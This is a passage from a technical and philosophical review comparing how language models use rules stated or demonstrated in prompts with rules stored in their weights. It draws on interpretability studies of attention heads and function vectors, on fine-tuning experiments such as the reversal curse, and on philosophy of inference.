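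The study covered 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, including base models, which have only learned to predict text, and post-trained versions, which have had further training to follow instructions and give better answers. As prompts, instructions and demonstrations worked about equally well:

| Model | Query alone | Five best instructions | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 15.3% | 71.1% | 75.3% |
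| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 10.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 12.8% | 76.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 7.7% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 16.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, post-trained | 14.7% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

Davidson and colleagues built each function vector from the 20 highest-scoring heads and added it a third of the way through the layers while the model processed the query alone. In the best models, the instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, still well short of the 83% to 85% that the post-trained models in the table reached with the instruction in the prompt.

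The vector had much less effect in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, although that model answered 77% of queries correctly when the prompt included an instruction. The researchers attribute this to the choice of layer, since the instruction vector worked best in this model when added nearly halfway through the layers. A vector can therefore fail at a given layer even in a model that follows the rule.

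Demonstration vectors reached higher accuracy than instruction vectors, but in an easier test. Davidson and colleagues added the demonstration vectors to prompts with ten shuffled demonstrations, which still show the model what an answer looks like. Instruction vectors did poorly in that test.

### Mostly different heads

Davidson and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and instructions mostly use different attention heads. The 20 top heads for each kind of prompt had 7 in common in each of the two Llama-3.2-3B models and only 4 in each of the two Llama-3.1-8B models. If a model represented a rule such as "name the capital" the same way however it received the rule, the same heads should rank highest for both kinds of prompt.

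The overlap is still far greater than expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average, or 0.6 in the 3-billion-weight models. The two mechanisms are therefore related, even if most of their important heads differ. In the shared heads, the activations from demonstrations and from instructions also became more similar in later layers.

Individual heads matter less for instructions. This table gives the average effect of a top head in the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, as the rise in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points:

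| 20 heads chosen using | Effect with demonstrations | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

In one Llama model, the best heads for demonstrations have about twice the effect of the best heads for instructions. In the other three, the ratio is between 3.6 and 4.8. The gap is smaller for the top 100 heads than for the top 20. Davidson and colleagues infer that the models use more heads to read an instruction than to read demonstrations.

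Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and taking the average outputs from the other. All of these did worse than the ordinary vectors. The drop in performance was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations than the other way around. The researchers think this suggests that instructions use heads that already play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, which they consider the more basic ability.

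The effects of individual heads support this asymmetry less than they seem to. In the table, instruction heads are more useful for demonstrations (0.37) than demonstration heads are for instructions (0.19), but the two numbers are on different scales, because the best heads reach 1.47 with demonstrations and only 0.67 with instructions. Instruction heads have 25% of the effect of the best demonstration heads, while demonstration heads have 28% of the effect of the best instruction heads. In the other three Llama models, the figures are 16% to 23% for instruction heads and 33% to 50% for demonstration heads, so the asymmetry is reversed. The evidence for it therefore comes from the mixed vectors.

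Adding both vectors to the same run gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone, except in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from pushing the activations further in a useful direction. Doubling one vector matched the pair less often when the researchers used the best layer for each model, so each vector may still hold some information that the other lacks.

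In the OLMo-2 models, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers) each made instruction vectors more effective. Accuracy with a written instruction hardly changed, so this training seems to have affected how the models represent the rule more than whether they follow it.

In three base models, the instruction vector from the post-trained version raised accuracy almost to the level that the post-trained model reached with it. In the base Llama-3.2 models, it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. At least some base models therefore already have later layers that can act on a vector they don't produce themselves.

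### Heads that write the name of the task

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of prompt by disabling heads and seeing which kind stops working. *Causal Head Gating (2025)* describes a method that multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains only the gates. In one experiment, the gates were trained to keep the post-trained Llama-3.2-3B accurate with one kind of prompt and make it fail with the other. They were trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth. The "instruction" prompts also contained one example.

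Here are the results when the sixth task was forming plurals:

| Gates trained to preserve | Accuracy with demonstrations | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 98% | 98% |
| Demonstrations | 92% | 0% |
| Instructions | 0% | 21% |

The model could lose the ability to follow the instruction while hardly getting worse at learning from demonstrations. The reverse separation was much less clean. Across six tasks, accuracy with demonstrations held up on four when the gates were meant to preserve it, and accuracy with instructions held up on three when the gates were meant to preserve that instead. The two abilities seem to rely on partly separate heads, though how separate depends on the task. But training gates to make a prompt fail may also disable abilities other than the model's grasp of the rule, such as reading a list of questions and answers.

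Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more in common between the two kinds of prompt by choosing the heads differently. They used the logit lens to convert each head's output into words and looked for heads whose top words describe the task. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, head 25 of layer 16 gives "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a prompt of country-capital pairs that doesn't contain the word "city". When the task is to name the company that makes a product, the same head gives "companies".

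The researchers call these lexical task heads. Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to instructions and demonstrations. But the threshold is low: a head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts, one of its top ten words is on a list of words for the task. The researchers chose the lists themselves, though lists written by other language models led to similar heads.

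Testing what these heads do gives more persuasive evidence than the overlap. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, scaled up the averages, and inserted them while the model processed only the query. Averages from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not, even though related tasks share many of the same heads. So the heads' output is specific to the task and works much the same whether the prompt gave instructions or demonstrations.

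Lexical task heads affect the answer indirectly, through other heads that Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, which output "Tokyo" when the model processes "Japan". When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads gave the correct answer, and they favoured it more strongly.

The strength of the signal may explain why some wordings work better than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms varied by a factor of four between differently worded prompts for the same task. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the lexical task heads and activated them more strongly. Scaling up these heads corrected some of the failures.

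A misleading demonstration weakens the signal from the heads for the intended task. For example, "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could illustrate either a product's maker or its country of origin, and prompts that included it activated the "company" heads less and the "country" heads more. "Japan: Tokyo" could have the same effect, since it fits both "capital" and "largest city".

Restoring lexical task heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues therefore describe these heads as only part of how a model represents a task, and accept that function vectors differ between instructions and demonstrations. The two findings are compatible because the methods select different heads. Davidson and colleagues choose heads by their effect on the answer, averaged over all tasks, while Yang and colleagues choose them by the words the heads write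 for each task.

In models that take images as well as text, instructions and examples can also substitute for each other. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took task vectors from written instructions and from text examples and inserted each into runs where the query was a picture. In one task, the model saw a flag and had to name the country's capital. In Idefics2, a vector from an instruction worked as well as one from five examples, and the average of the two did 18% better than the vector from examples. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task more generally and the examples clarify the form of the answer, which would mean that the two vectors contain different information even though they work equally well.

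These methods do not find one common internal trace that a rule leaves both when a prompt states it and when a prompt demonstrates it. Some of the heads involved are the same, but many are not. Davidson and colleagues note that their method did not identify a common representation, but that this does not prove there is none. For example, a search based on function vectors would have missed much of what the lexical task heads have in common. A common representation could also be spread over many heads, or take a form that neither method detects.

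### A rule represented before the query

Li, Campbell and colleagues found that when a prompt contains demonstrations, a usable task vector forms only at the last token before the answer, after the model has read the query. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model represents an instruction earlier. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, and pairs of tasks with the same queries but different instructions. For example, the model had to give an animal's typical colour under one instruction and say whether the animal can fly under the other.

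Researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, into a run that contained only a filler token and the query. The copied activations helped the model give the right answer for that instruction. These activations cannot depend on the query, because a token receives information only from earlier positions. A stated rule can therefore reach the rest of the computation in a form that is the same for every query, unlike an exact patch, which has to change with the query.

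However, a vector from a single layer had only a weak effect. Copying the activations from two layers at once, such as layers 3 and 7, helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity and conclude that the vectors interact nonlinearly.

One of their measures, the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, would make this look stronger than it is. It is 1 if the answer is the most probable token, 1/2 if it is the second most probable, and so on. Suppose that each layer alone moves the answer from 20th to 10th place, and both together move it to first. The reciprocal rank then rises by 0.05 for each layer alone and by 0.95 for the pair, although each layer may have added the same amount to the answer's score with or without the other. The researchers found the same pattern in the scores themselves, which don't have this problem.

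Superadditivity would affect the other experiments in this section, because most of them measure one head at a time. If two heads help only when both are active, each scores low when measured alone. This could be one reason instructions seem to rely on many heads with small effects.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the vectors act as circuit selectors, meaning that the later layers process the query along different paths depending on the instruction. They also conclude that base models form vectors for instructions, but that these vectors can select a path only after post-training. If post-training mainly changes the vector and not the layers that act on it, this is consistent with the finding that some base models respond to a vector from their post-trained version.

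### Finding "not" and finding what it applies to

Rules stated in words often depend on small logical words. "Name a city that is the capital" and "Name a city that is not the capital" differ by one word but call for different answers. A model that has a rule for "not" should apply it in sentences it has never seen. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this kind of ability, which they called systematicity, requires structured internal representations. Correct answers alone don't show that a system has such representations.

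Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested this with function vectors and task vectors. They took the vectors from demonstrations rather than instructions, so the study is more about the logical word than the stated rule. One task was to find the negation word in a sentence, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". Another was to find its scope, the words it applies to, here "call customer service often".

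The sentences came from a collection of reviews, and the demonstrations and the test used different combinations of words. Each model first did the tasks with ten demonstrations in its prompt. The baselines were simple rules that ignore meaning, such as always answering "not" or treating everything from the negation word to the end of the sentence as its scope.

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
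|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym of a word | 64.5% | 65.1% | not applicable |
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put the scope in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark every token as inside or outside the scope | 0% | 0% | 55.7% |

Accuracy varied greatly with the answer format, whereas a model that understood scope would do about equally well in any format. Even the best results on the negation word were no better than always answering "not".

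Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted vectors from the demonstrations and inserted them into runs on new sentences without demonstrations. They tested only sentences that the model had answered correctly with the full prompt. For the negation word, the vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, about the same as for antonyms. For the scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%. Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope, perhaps because a task vector overwrites an activation and so removes earlier results, while a function vector is added to the activation and leaves them in place.

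The vector for finding the negation word carries over to unseen sentences, but if most of the correct answers are "not", a vector that simply makes "not" more probable would also pass the test, just as a preference for city names can produce many capitals. Finding the scope depends on the structure of each sentence, so a fixed preference for certain words would not be enough. The answer also usually has several tokens, which makes it harder for a single vector to produce. Neither task tests whether the model applies negation, for example by concluding that the writer rarely calls customer service.

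### Rules that conflict

A model may receive a rule that conflicts with another one in its prompt or with what it learned in training. Luo and colleagues studied conflicts between two instructions. They gave Idefics2 a picture and a task, then introduced a second task that conflicted with it. The second task was either a written instruction in the system prompt or a vector extracted from that instruction. The table gives how often the model's answer showed an attempt at the second task, as judged by another model, GPT-4o:

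| Kind of conflict | Second task absent | In the system prompt | Inserted as a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the picture | 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Format of the answer | 15% | 49% | 59% |
| Inventing a title or name | 8% | 6% | 65% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | 15% | 15% | 42% |

The instruction worked much better as a vector than as text, except for formats, where a model can often follow both instructions at once. One reason may be that text leaves both rules in the prompt, and the model has to choose between them. Inserting the vector replaces the activation at one position, which probably also removes some of what the model had represented there about the first task.

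A rule that conflicts with training has to compete with weights that the prompt does not change. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, redefined familiar logical symbols. In Boolean algebra, $AB$ normally means "A and B", $A + B$ means "A or B", and $A'$ means "not A". One prompt instead defined $AB$ as $A + B$ and asked for a simpler form of $AB + A'B$. With the new definition, this is

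$$(A + B) + (A' + B) = 1$$

because either A or not A is always true. With the normal meaning, the answer is $B$. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition, while ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered $B$. On another prompt, which gave a nonstandard definition of a NAND gate (a circuit component that normally outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1), Claude used the standard meaning and ChatGPT followed the prompt.

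Thota and colleagues call this semantic override and describe it as the most common error, but their evidence for that is thin. The test had 30 prompts, and each model answered each one once. The accuracies on redefined symbols, 85.7%, 85.7% and 71.4%, correspond to six, six and five correct answers out of seven. The published error breakdown also covers only a third of Claude's errors and two-thirds of ChatGPT's. The results do show that a model can be given an explicit definition and still use the meaning it learned in training, though these models followed the new definition most of the time.

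A harder case is a premise that should replace one learned fact and leave the others in use. Suppose a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and asks which country it is in. The model has to accept the premise and use its own knowledge that Rome is in Italy. Answering "France" would ignore the premise, and answering "Rome" would only repeat it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning (2025)* reports both failures on two-step questions, with models ignoring the context or relying on it too much. Neither different prompts nor fine-tuning eliminated these failures. Pretraining on counterfactual examples helped, but it could make models worse at ordinary factual tasks.

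## How the same rule behaves in the prompt and in the weights

If a rule in the prompt worked just like a change to the weights, a model would generalise from it in the same way whether it got the rule from the prompt or from training. Researchers test this by giving models the same information both ways, and the results often differ. But ordinary fine-tuning is only one way to change weights, and if a difference disappears when researchers train the weights differently, it came from the training method. A difference is evidence against the analogy if it remains even when training works well.

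### Rules and resemblances

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used a test that separates two ways of generalising. Every item has two features. The first is A or B, and the second is X or W. The model gets the labels of three combinations and has to label the fourth:

| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| AX | star |
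| AW | star |
| BW | circle |
| BX | ? |

The simplest rule that fits the examples uses only the first feature, so it labels BX a circle. A learner that compares BX with its examples chooses each label half the time, because BX shares X with an example labeled star and B with an example labeled circle.

Chan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. To test learning in the weights, they kept the labels the same throughout training and put nothing useful in the context. The network then always labelled BX by the rule. To test learning from context, they trained a network on sequences with new random labels each time, so that it had to read the labels from the context, and then put the three combinations in its context. It chose "star" and "circle" equally often. It wasn't just guessing, because it never chose a further label that was also available.

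This looks like two different kinds of learning, but gradient descent can produce both results. Write each item as four numbers, one each for A, B, X and W, so that AX is (1, 0, 1, 0), and let star be +1 and circle −1. Starting from zero, one gradient step on a linear model gives weights proportional to

$$(1,0,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) - (0,1,0,1) = (2, -1, 1, 0)$$

For BX these weights give $-1 + 1 = 0$, a tie. If gradient descent continues until the weights fit all three examples, they reach $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, which ignores the second feature and gives −1, a circle. The context network might therefore resemble the other network stopped early. The calculation doesn't show that it does, but it makes the contrast weak evidence against the analogy.

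Language models also behave differently from the small networks. Chan and colleagues gave language models the same test in the prompt, using words for shapes and colours as features and nonsense words as labels. Compared with a control condition in which no single feature gave a rule, a model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion hardly at all. They did not test what the language models learn in their weights, because that would have required controlling the training data.

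A small transformer also became rule-based in context after training on sequences that required the rule, but making the small networks larger did not have this effect. Training can therefore change how a model generalises from its prompt.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Most later comparisons use facts instead of labelled items, and they go back to a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some people's names always came before their descriptions, and others' always came after. There were 30 facts of each kind, each in 30 wordings. The questions then followed the trained order or reversed it:

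| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help. But when GPT-4 has "A is B" in its prompt, it easily infers "B is A".

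Berglund and colleagues found the same thing with stated rules. They fine-tuned Llama models, with up to 30 billion weights, on instructions of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*" or "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". The training data also contained worked examples for 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, and the models were tested on the other 100. Although the two wordings state the same rule, the models learned it only when the question came first in the instruction. Accuracy was above 80% in that case and below 7% when the answer came first.

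A likely reason is that next-token training on a sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" teaches the model to produce her description after her name, but not her name after the description. In a prompt, attention lets the tokens of the description take in information about the name before them, so the model can retrieve her name when a later question mentions the film.

Other training methods reduce the failure. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved accuracy on reversals. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

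If we judge a difference by whether better training removes it, the reversal result mostly shows that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to install a fact. It is also evidence against the idea that reading a sentence is like fine-tuning on it, because the two have different effects. The exact patch is unaffected, since a patch computed from the prompt and the reversed question does produce the name.

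A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared bidirectional training objectives and found that models could reverse a fact only if training required them to predict the name itself. The activations suggested that the models stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries.

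### Inferences from invented facts

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. Besides Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, it uses nonsense words so that the model cannot already know the answers. One dataset has comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tests whether the model can tell if glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Another has syllogisms, where the model should infer "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

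The largest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by a nonsense word. For some categories, called "held-out", the training data includes only the larger group they belong to, and the model has to infer the rest.

Lampinen and colleagues scored the model by which of several answers it gave the highest probability. They present the accuracies as charts, which show this pattern:

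| Test | Fine-tuned on the documents | Documents in the prompt | Fine-tuned with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | near zero | near 100% | about as high as with the prompt |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | lower | somewhat better | better still |
| Syllogisms | above chance | much better | better still |
| Categories, reversals and syllogisms | above chance | better | often better than with the prompt |
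| Held-out categories | poor | little better | still poor |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than guessing among the four names the test offered. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question. The score therefore reflects this learned preference as well as the model's failure to make the inference.

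For the last column, the team had a language model write out inferences from the documents in its prompt, such as rewordings, reversals and conclusions that link several documents. They then fine-tuned on both the inferences and the documents. This closed most of the gap even though the inferences only stated what already followed from the documents, which again suggests that the gap came from how people usually fine-tune.

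On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also considerably lowered accuracy when the documents were in the prompt.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen tried a different remedy with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026). After fine-tuning the model on new facts, they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, rewarding correct answers. It then did about as well on syllogisms as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It kept this ability on a second set of facts that it had not practiced reasoning about, whereas the benefit of added inferences disappeared.

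Writing out the reasoning moves facts from the weights into the context, where the model can combine them. This helped with reversals that could not be inferred from a chain of other facts, but it still did much worse than the model with the documents in its prompt. It could generate a name and check it against the facts in its weights, but these checks were unreliable.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to describe this failure. They measure what any memory is worth, in the context or in the weights, by how many bits it saves in encoding the correct answer. If the model's probability for the answer rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the memory has saved two bits. On average,

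$$\text{saving} = \text{bits stored about the answer} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's expectations about what answers look like, which even demonstrations with random labels can provide. Decoding loss is what the model loses by not making the best use of its memory. For reversals, the fine-tuned weights may hold much of the information needed, since one could ask the model for the description of every name and look for a match. If so, the failure is largely due to decoding loss.

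The equation applies equally to prompts and fine-tuning because it follows from splitting a logarithm into three parts. It would hold for any memory, so it is not evidence that prompts and fine-tuning work alike.

### Where the weights do better

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking on a different task. They taught 18 open-weight models invented languages, each a set of symbol strings generated by a grammar. For example, one grammar rule turns a symbol into either "3 1" or "1 2 3". The models received example strings without instructions, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. The score is the chance that a model gives a random correct string a higher probability than a random string with a single error, so guessing would score 0.5.

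Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 with 512 or more examples. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. When fine-tuning and prompting used the same examples, fine-tuning usually scored higher, and the gap grew with the number of examples. When Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar for the test, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only the smallest change.

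These results fit with those on facts. With strings from the grammar, the model does exactly what fine-tuning trained it to do, but it never practised answering reversed questions. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning generalises better overall. The models were also fairly small, with at most 13 billion weights, and had not been trained to follow instructions.

Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the same strings were difficult for both routes. The two routes' losses on individual strings were correlated, but the correlation weakened as the number of examples increased and both routes learned the language better. Poor fine-tuning can't explain this, so it counts against the analogy more directly than the reversal failure does. The evidence is still modest, because once a model has learned a language well, the remaining differences in its loss between correct strings may be mostly noise,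 which would also weaken the correlation.

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested the literal version of the idea by letting models take gradient steps on a document as they read it. After every 128 tokens, one step changed the output matrices of the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. The model could attend to only the last 2,048 tokens. The table gives the average loss of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with ordinary softmax attention, on 20 books:

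| Condition | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Last 2,048 tokens, fixed weights | 3.093 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens, fixed weights | 3.091 |
| Last 2,048 tokens, weights updated while reading | 2.922 |

The gradient steps helped and the longer context did not. The result was reversed on eight tests that mostly required finding or using information in a document. Cutting off the earlier text lowered scores by 6 to 50 percentage points, and updating the weights on the whole document recovered none of that loss. Saka concludes that the gradient steps pick up a document's style and vocabulary, whereas attention copies specific content.

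One of Saka's results favours the analogy. Some newer models use linear attention in three out of four blocks, with a fast-weight matrix that the delta rule updates at each token. Gradient steps lowered the loss by 0.5% in Qwen3.5-4B, which has this design, and by 8% in Qwen3-4B, which uses softmax attention. According to Saka, the fast weights already make the adjustment that a gradient step would add. But the two models are separate releases, so other differences may contribute to the gap.

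Saka also compared two ways of storing a statement in the weights. Training on the text of facts gave 30% recall, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt. For rules about triples of whole numbers, Saka used context distillation, training a small adapter to reproduce a prompted model's judgements. Over 100 games, two models scored 0.83 and 0.88 with the adapter, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 with the rule in the prompt. A rule can therefore behave almost identically in the prompt and in the weights, at least on the kind of judgement that the training copied. The scores don't show whether the adapted model could state the rule or reason from it.

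### Removal, cancellation, length and side effects

Removing a rule from the prompt removes its effect on the next run, provided that the model starts again without it. Language models save the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. As Chlon and Huang point out, stopping the model from attending to the deleted words isn't enough. The saved entries for every later token already contain information from those words, so the model has to recompute all of them.

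How long a change lasts depends on what people keep, so it is weak evidence of whether a prompt acted like a weight change. A weight change normally stays until someone reverses it, but Saka restored the original weights before each new document, so the changes lasted no longer than a prompt. Researchers can also save a task vector or the constants from linearised attention and use them after the prompt is gone.

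In the regression construction, later demonstrations can cancel earlier ones. If (1, −2) and (2, −4) follow (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum that determines $m$ returns to zero. The instruction "Ignore the examples above" contains no opposite examples, so it works only if the model applies it to the earlier text. Whether a rule in the prompt takes effect can therefore depend on another sentence about that rule.

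A sentence in the prompt can also override a rule in the weights, as when Thota and colleagues redefined logical symbols, but it doesn't do so reliably. One part of a prompt doesn't reliably override another either. In Luo and colleagues' study, Idefics2 often didn't follow the conflicting instructions.

A direct comparison would put a rule in a model's prompt, train the same rule into a copy of the model, and add a sentence cancelling the rule to both prompts. We might expect the trained copy to keep following the rule more often, because its training rewarded following the rule and never mentioned exceptions. But that result might reflect only the choice of training examples, which could have included cases where the rule was cancelled.

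A rule in the prompt can also have less effect as the context grows. Softmax makes attention shares add up to one, so attention to other tokens leaves less for the rule. If a head spread its attention evenly, a ten-token rule would get 10% of it in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.1% in a prompt of 10,000. Trained heads are more selective, but other tokens still reduce the rule's share. Lampinen and colleagues found that documents in a long prompt interfered with one another, and gave the model only an eighth of the documents in their largest datasets. Ghosh and colleagues found that repeating examples in the prompt made results worse, whereas fine-tuning usually benefits from several passes.

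A rule stored in a weight matrix doesn't weaken in this way as the prompt gets longer, although later training can overwrite it. This difference counts against the analogy for softmax attention. One could compute a new patch for each prompt length to match the weakened effect, but unlike a stored rule, that patch would depend on how much unrelated text the prompt contains.

Weight changes can damage other abilities. Saka's training on the text of facts lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 36 to 38 points, however strong the training was. The adapter trained on judgements left GSM8K accuracy unchanged, and Ye and colleagues' distilled models kept nearly all their ability to follow instructions. So the damage depends largely on the training method. A prompt can also interfere by distracting the model or taking up space, but only in the runs that include it.

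### How training chooses between context and weights

A model's training also determines which answers it will look for in the prompt and which it will store. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, describe the choice with a simplified model:

$$f(x) = \alpha(x)\,g(x) + \big(1 - \alpha(x)\big)\,h(x)$$

Here $g$ is a table that stores an answer for each input, $h$ copies a weighted mixture of the labels in the context, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the model relies on the table. Training adjusts $\alpha$ to favour whichever predictor has the lower error on that input.

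The table's error on an input falls as the number of training examples of that input, $N$, grows, and its excess over the best possible error can shrink in proportion to $1/N$. The error of copying doesn't depend on $N$, but its minimum rises with the number of irrelevant labels in the context. Suppose the table's excess error is $2/N$ and copying's is always 0.1. The model should then copy when training included fewer than 20 examples of an input and use the table when it included more.

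Training data with many rare items whose answers appear in the context will therefore produce in-context learning, and frequent items will produce stored answers. With longer training, the model sees more examples of the rare items too, so it can learn to use its context and later stop doing so. Small transformers trained on artificial data and on images of handwritten characters followed these predictions. The theory doesn't predict what happens when both methods can be equally accurate. In some of these experiments, in-context learning persisted in that case, though other researchers had found that it could fade.

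In another example, the Markov chain networks of Gibson and colleagues switched from counting to memorising as further training kept lowering the error on the training chains. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* also finds a sharp transition as training tasks become more varied, and concludes from a small transformer that the parts that memorise and those that generalise are largely independent.

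Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyse how in-context learning and learning in the weights develop together in attention-only transformers. Their tasks include finding an earlier copy of a token and repeating what followed it. They show that the weights can be described by a few coordinates, each standing for a simple operation. One operation matches a token with an earlier copy of itself, which in-context learning needs. Another matches it with a fixed partner, an association that has to be stored in the weights. They prove that the statistics of the training data govern the competition between the two kinds of learning. They also prove that weights described by these coordinates remain so during training, but they show only in experiments that ordinary starting weights move towards such a description.

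At least for small networks, these studies are evidence against the strong version of the analogy, in which learning from context and storing information in the weights are the same mechanism. If they were, training would not strengthen one at the expense of the other.

The trade-off also appears in a language model. Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano to memorise certain data and found that this could reduce its ability to learn from its context. Storing one answer in the weights can change how a model uses later prompts, and testing only the stored answer would miss this side effect.

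## Whether a rule in the prompt acts as a premise or as a rule of inference

A rule can affect a model differently when the model reads it than when it trains on it, but this doesn't tell us which role the rule plays during reading. It may remain a premise, which some further step has to use, or it may act as a rule of inference and take the model directly from "Egypt" to "Cairo". Philosophers have proposed several standards that help distinguish these roles, mostly with human reasoners in mind.

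### What moves a reasoner to the conclusion

Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, separates three questions about Carroll's dialogue: whether premises A and B imply conclusion Z, whether good reasons to believe A and B are good reasons to believe Z, and what moves a person to believe Z. He argues that someone can accept the implication and the reasons and still not be moved. The question about prompts is of the third kind, namely what takes a model from "Map a country to its capital city" and "Egypt" to "Cairo".

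Ryle's answer was that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason in accordance with it. In his 1946 paper he imagined a chess player who teaches a poor opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because knowing how to play isn't a matter of learning more sentences. Engel reports that Ryle also called a rule of inference an "inference ticket", a licence to pass from premises to conclusion. The philosopher Peter Geach objected that a valid argument doesn't need a licence any more than it needs another premise.

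The philosopher W. V. Quine used Carroll's regress in 1936 against the idea that logic rests on general conventions. As Engel explains, applying a general convention to a particular argument requires reasoning that the argument is an instance of it, and this reasoning uses the logic that the convention was supposed to provide. A rule in a prompt has the same gap between the general rule and the particular case, because "Map a country to its capital city" doesn't mention Egypt.

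The forum post *Created Already In Motion* says the Tortoise's mind lacks a built-in process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever they already include X and "if X then Y". The post quotes Douglas Hofstadter's remark that the Tortoise flattens every rule of inference into "a mere string of the system". The remark aptly describes what happens when someone types a rule into a prompt.

Barry Stroud generalized the point in *Inference, Belief, and Understanding* (1979). When someone believes one thing on the basis of another, something other than a further proposition they accept must account for the connection. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding could do this. Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, holds that someone who fully understands the premises of a simple inference can draw the conclusion without further thought. He reports that Stroud rejected this because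 no specific belief can be a requirement for having a concept. Engel reports that Stroud basically took the Tortoise not to understand what it accepts. The two reports would be consistent if understanding "if" were an ability instead of a belief, though neither Marcus nor Engel says so.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

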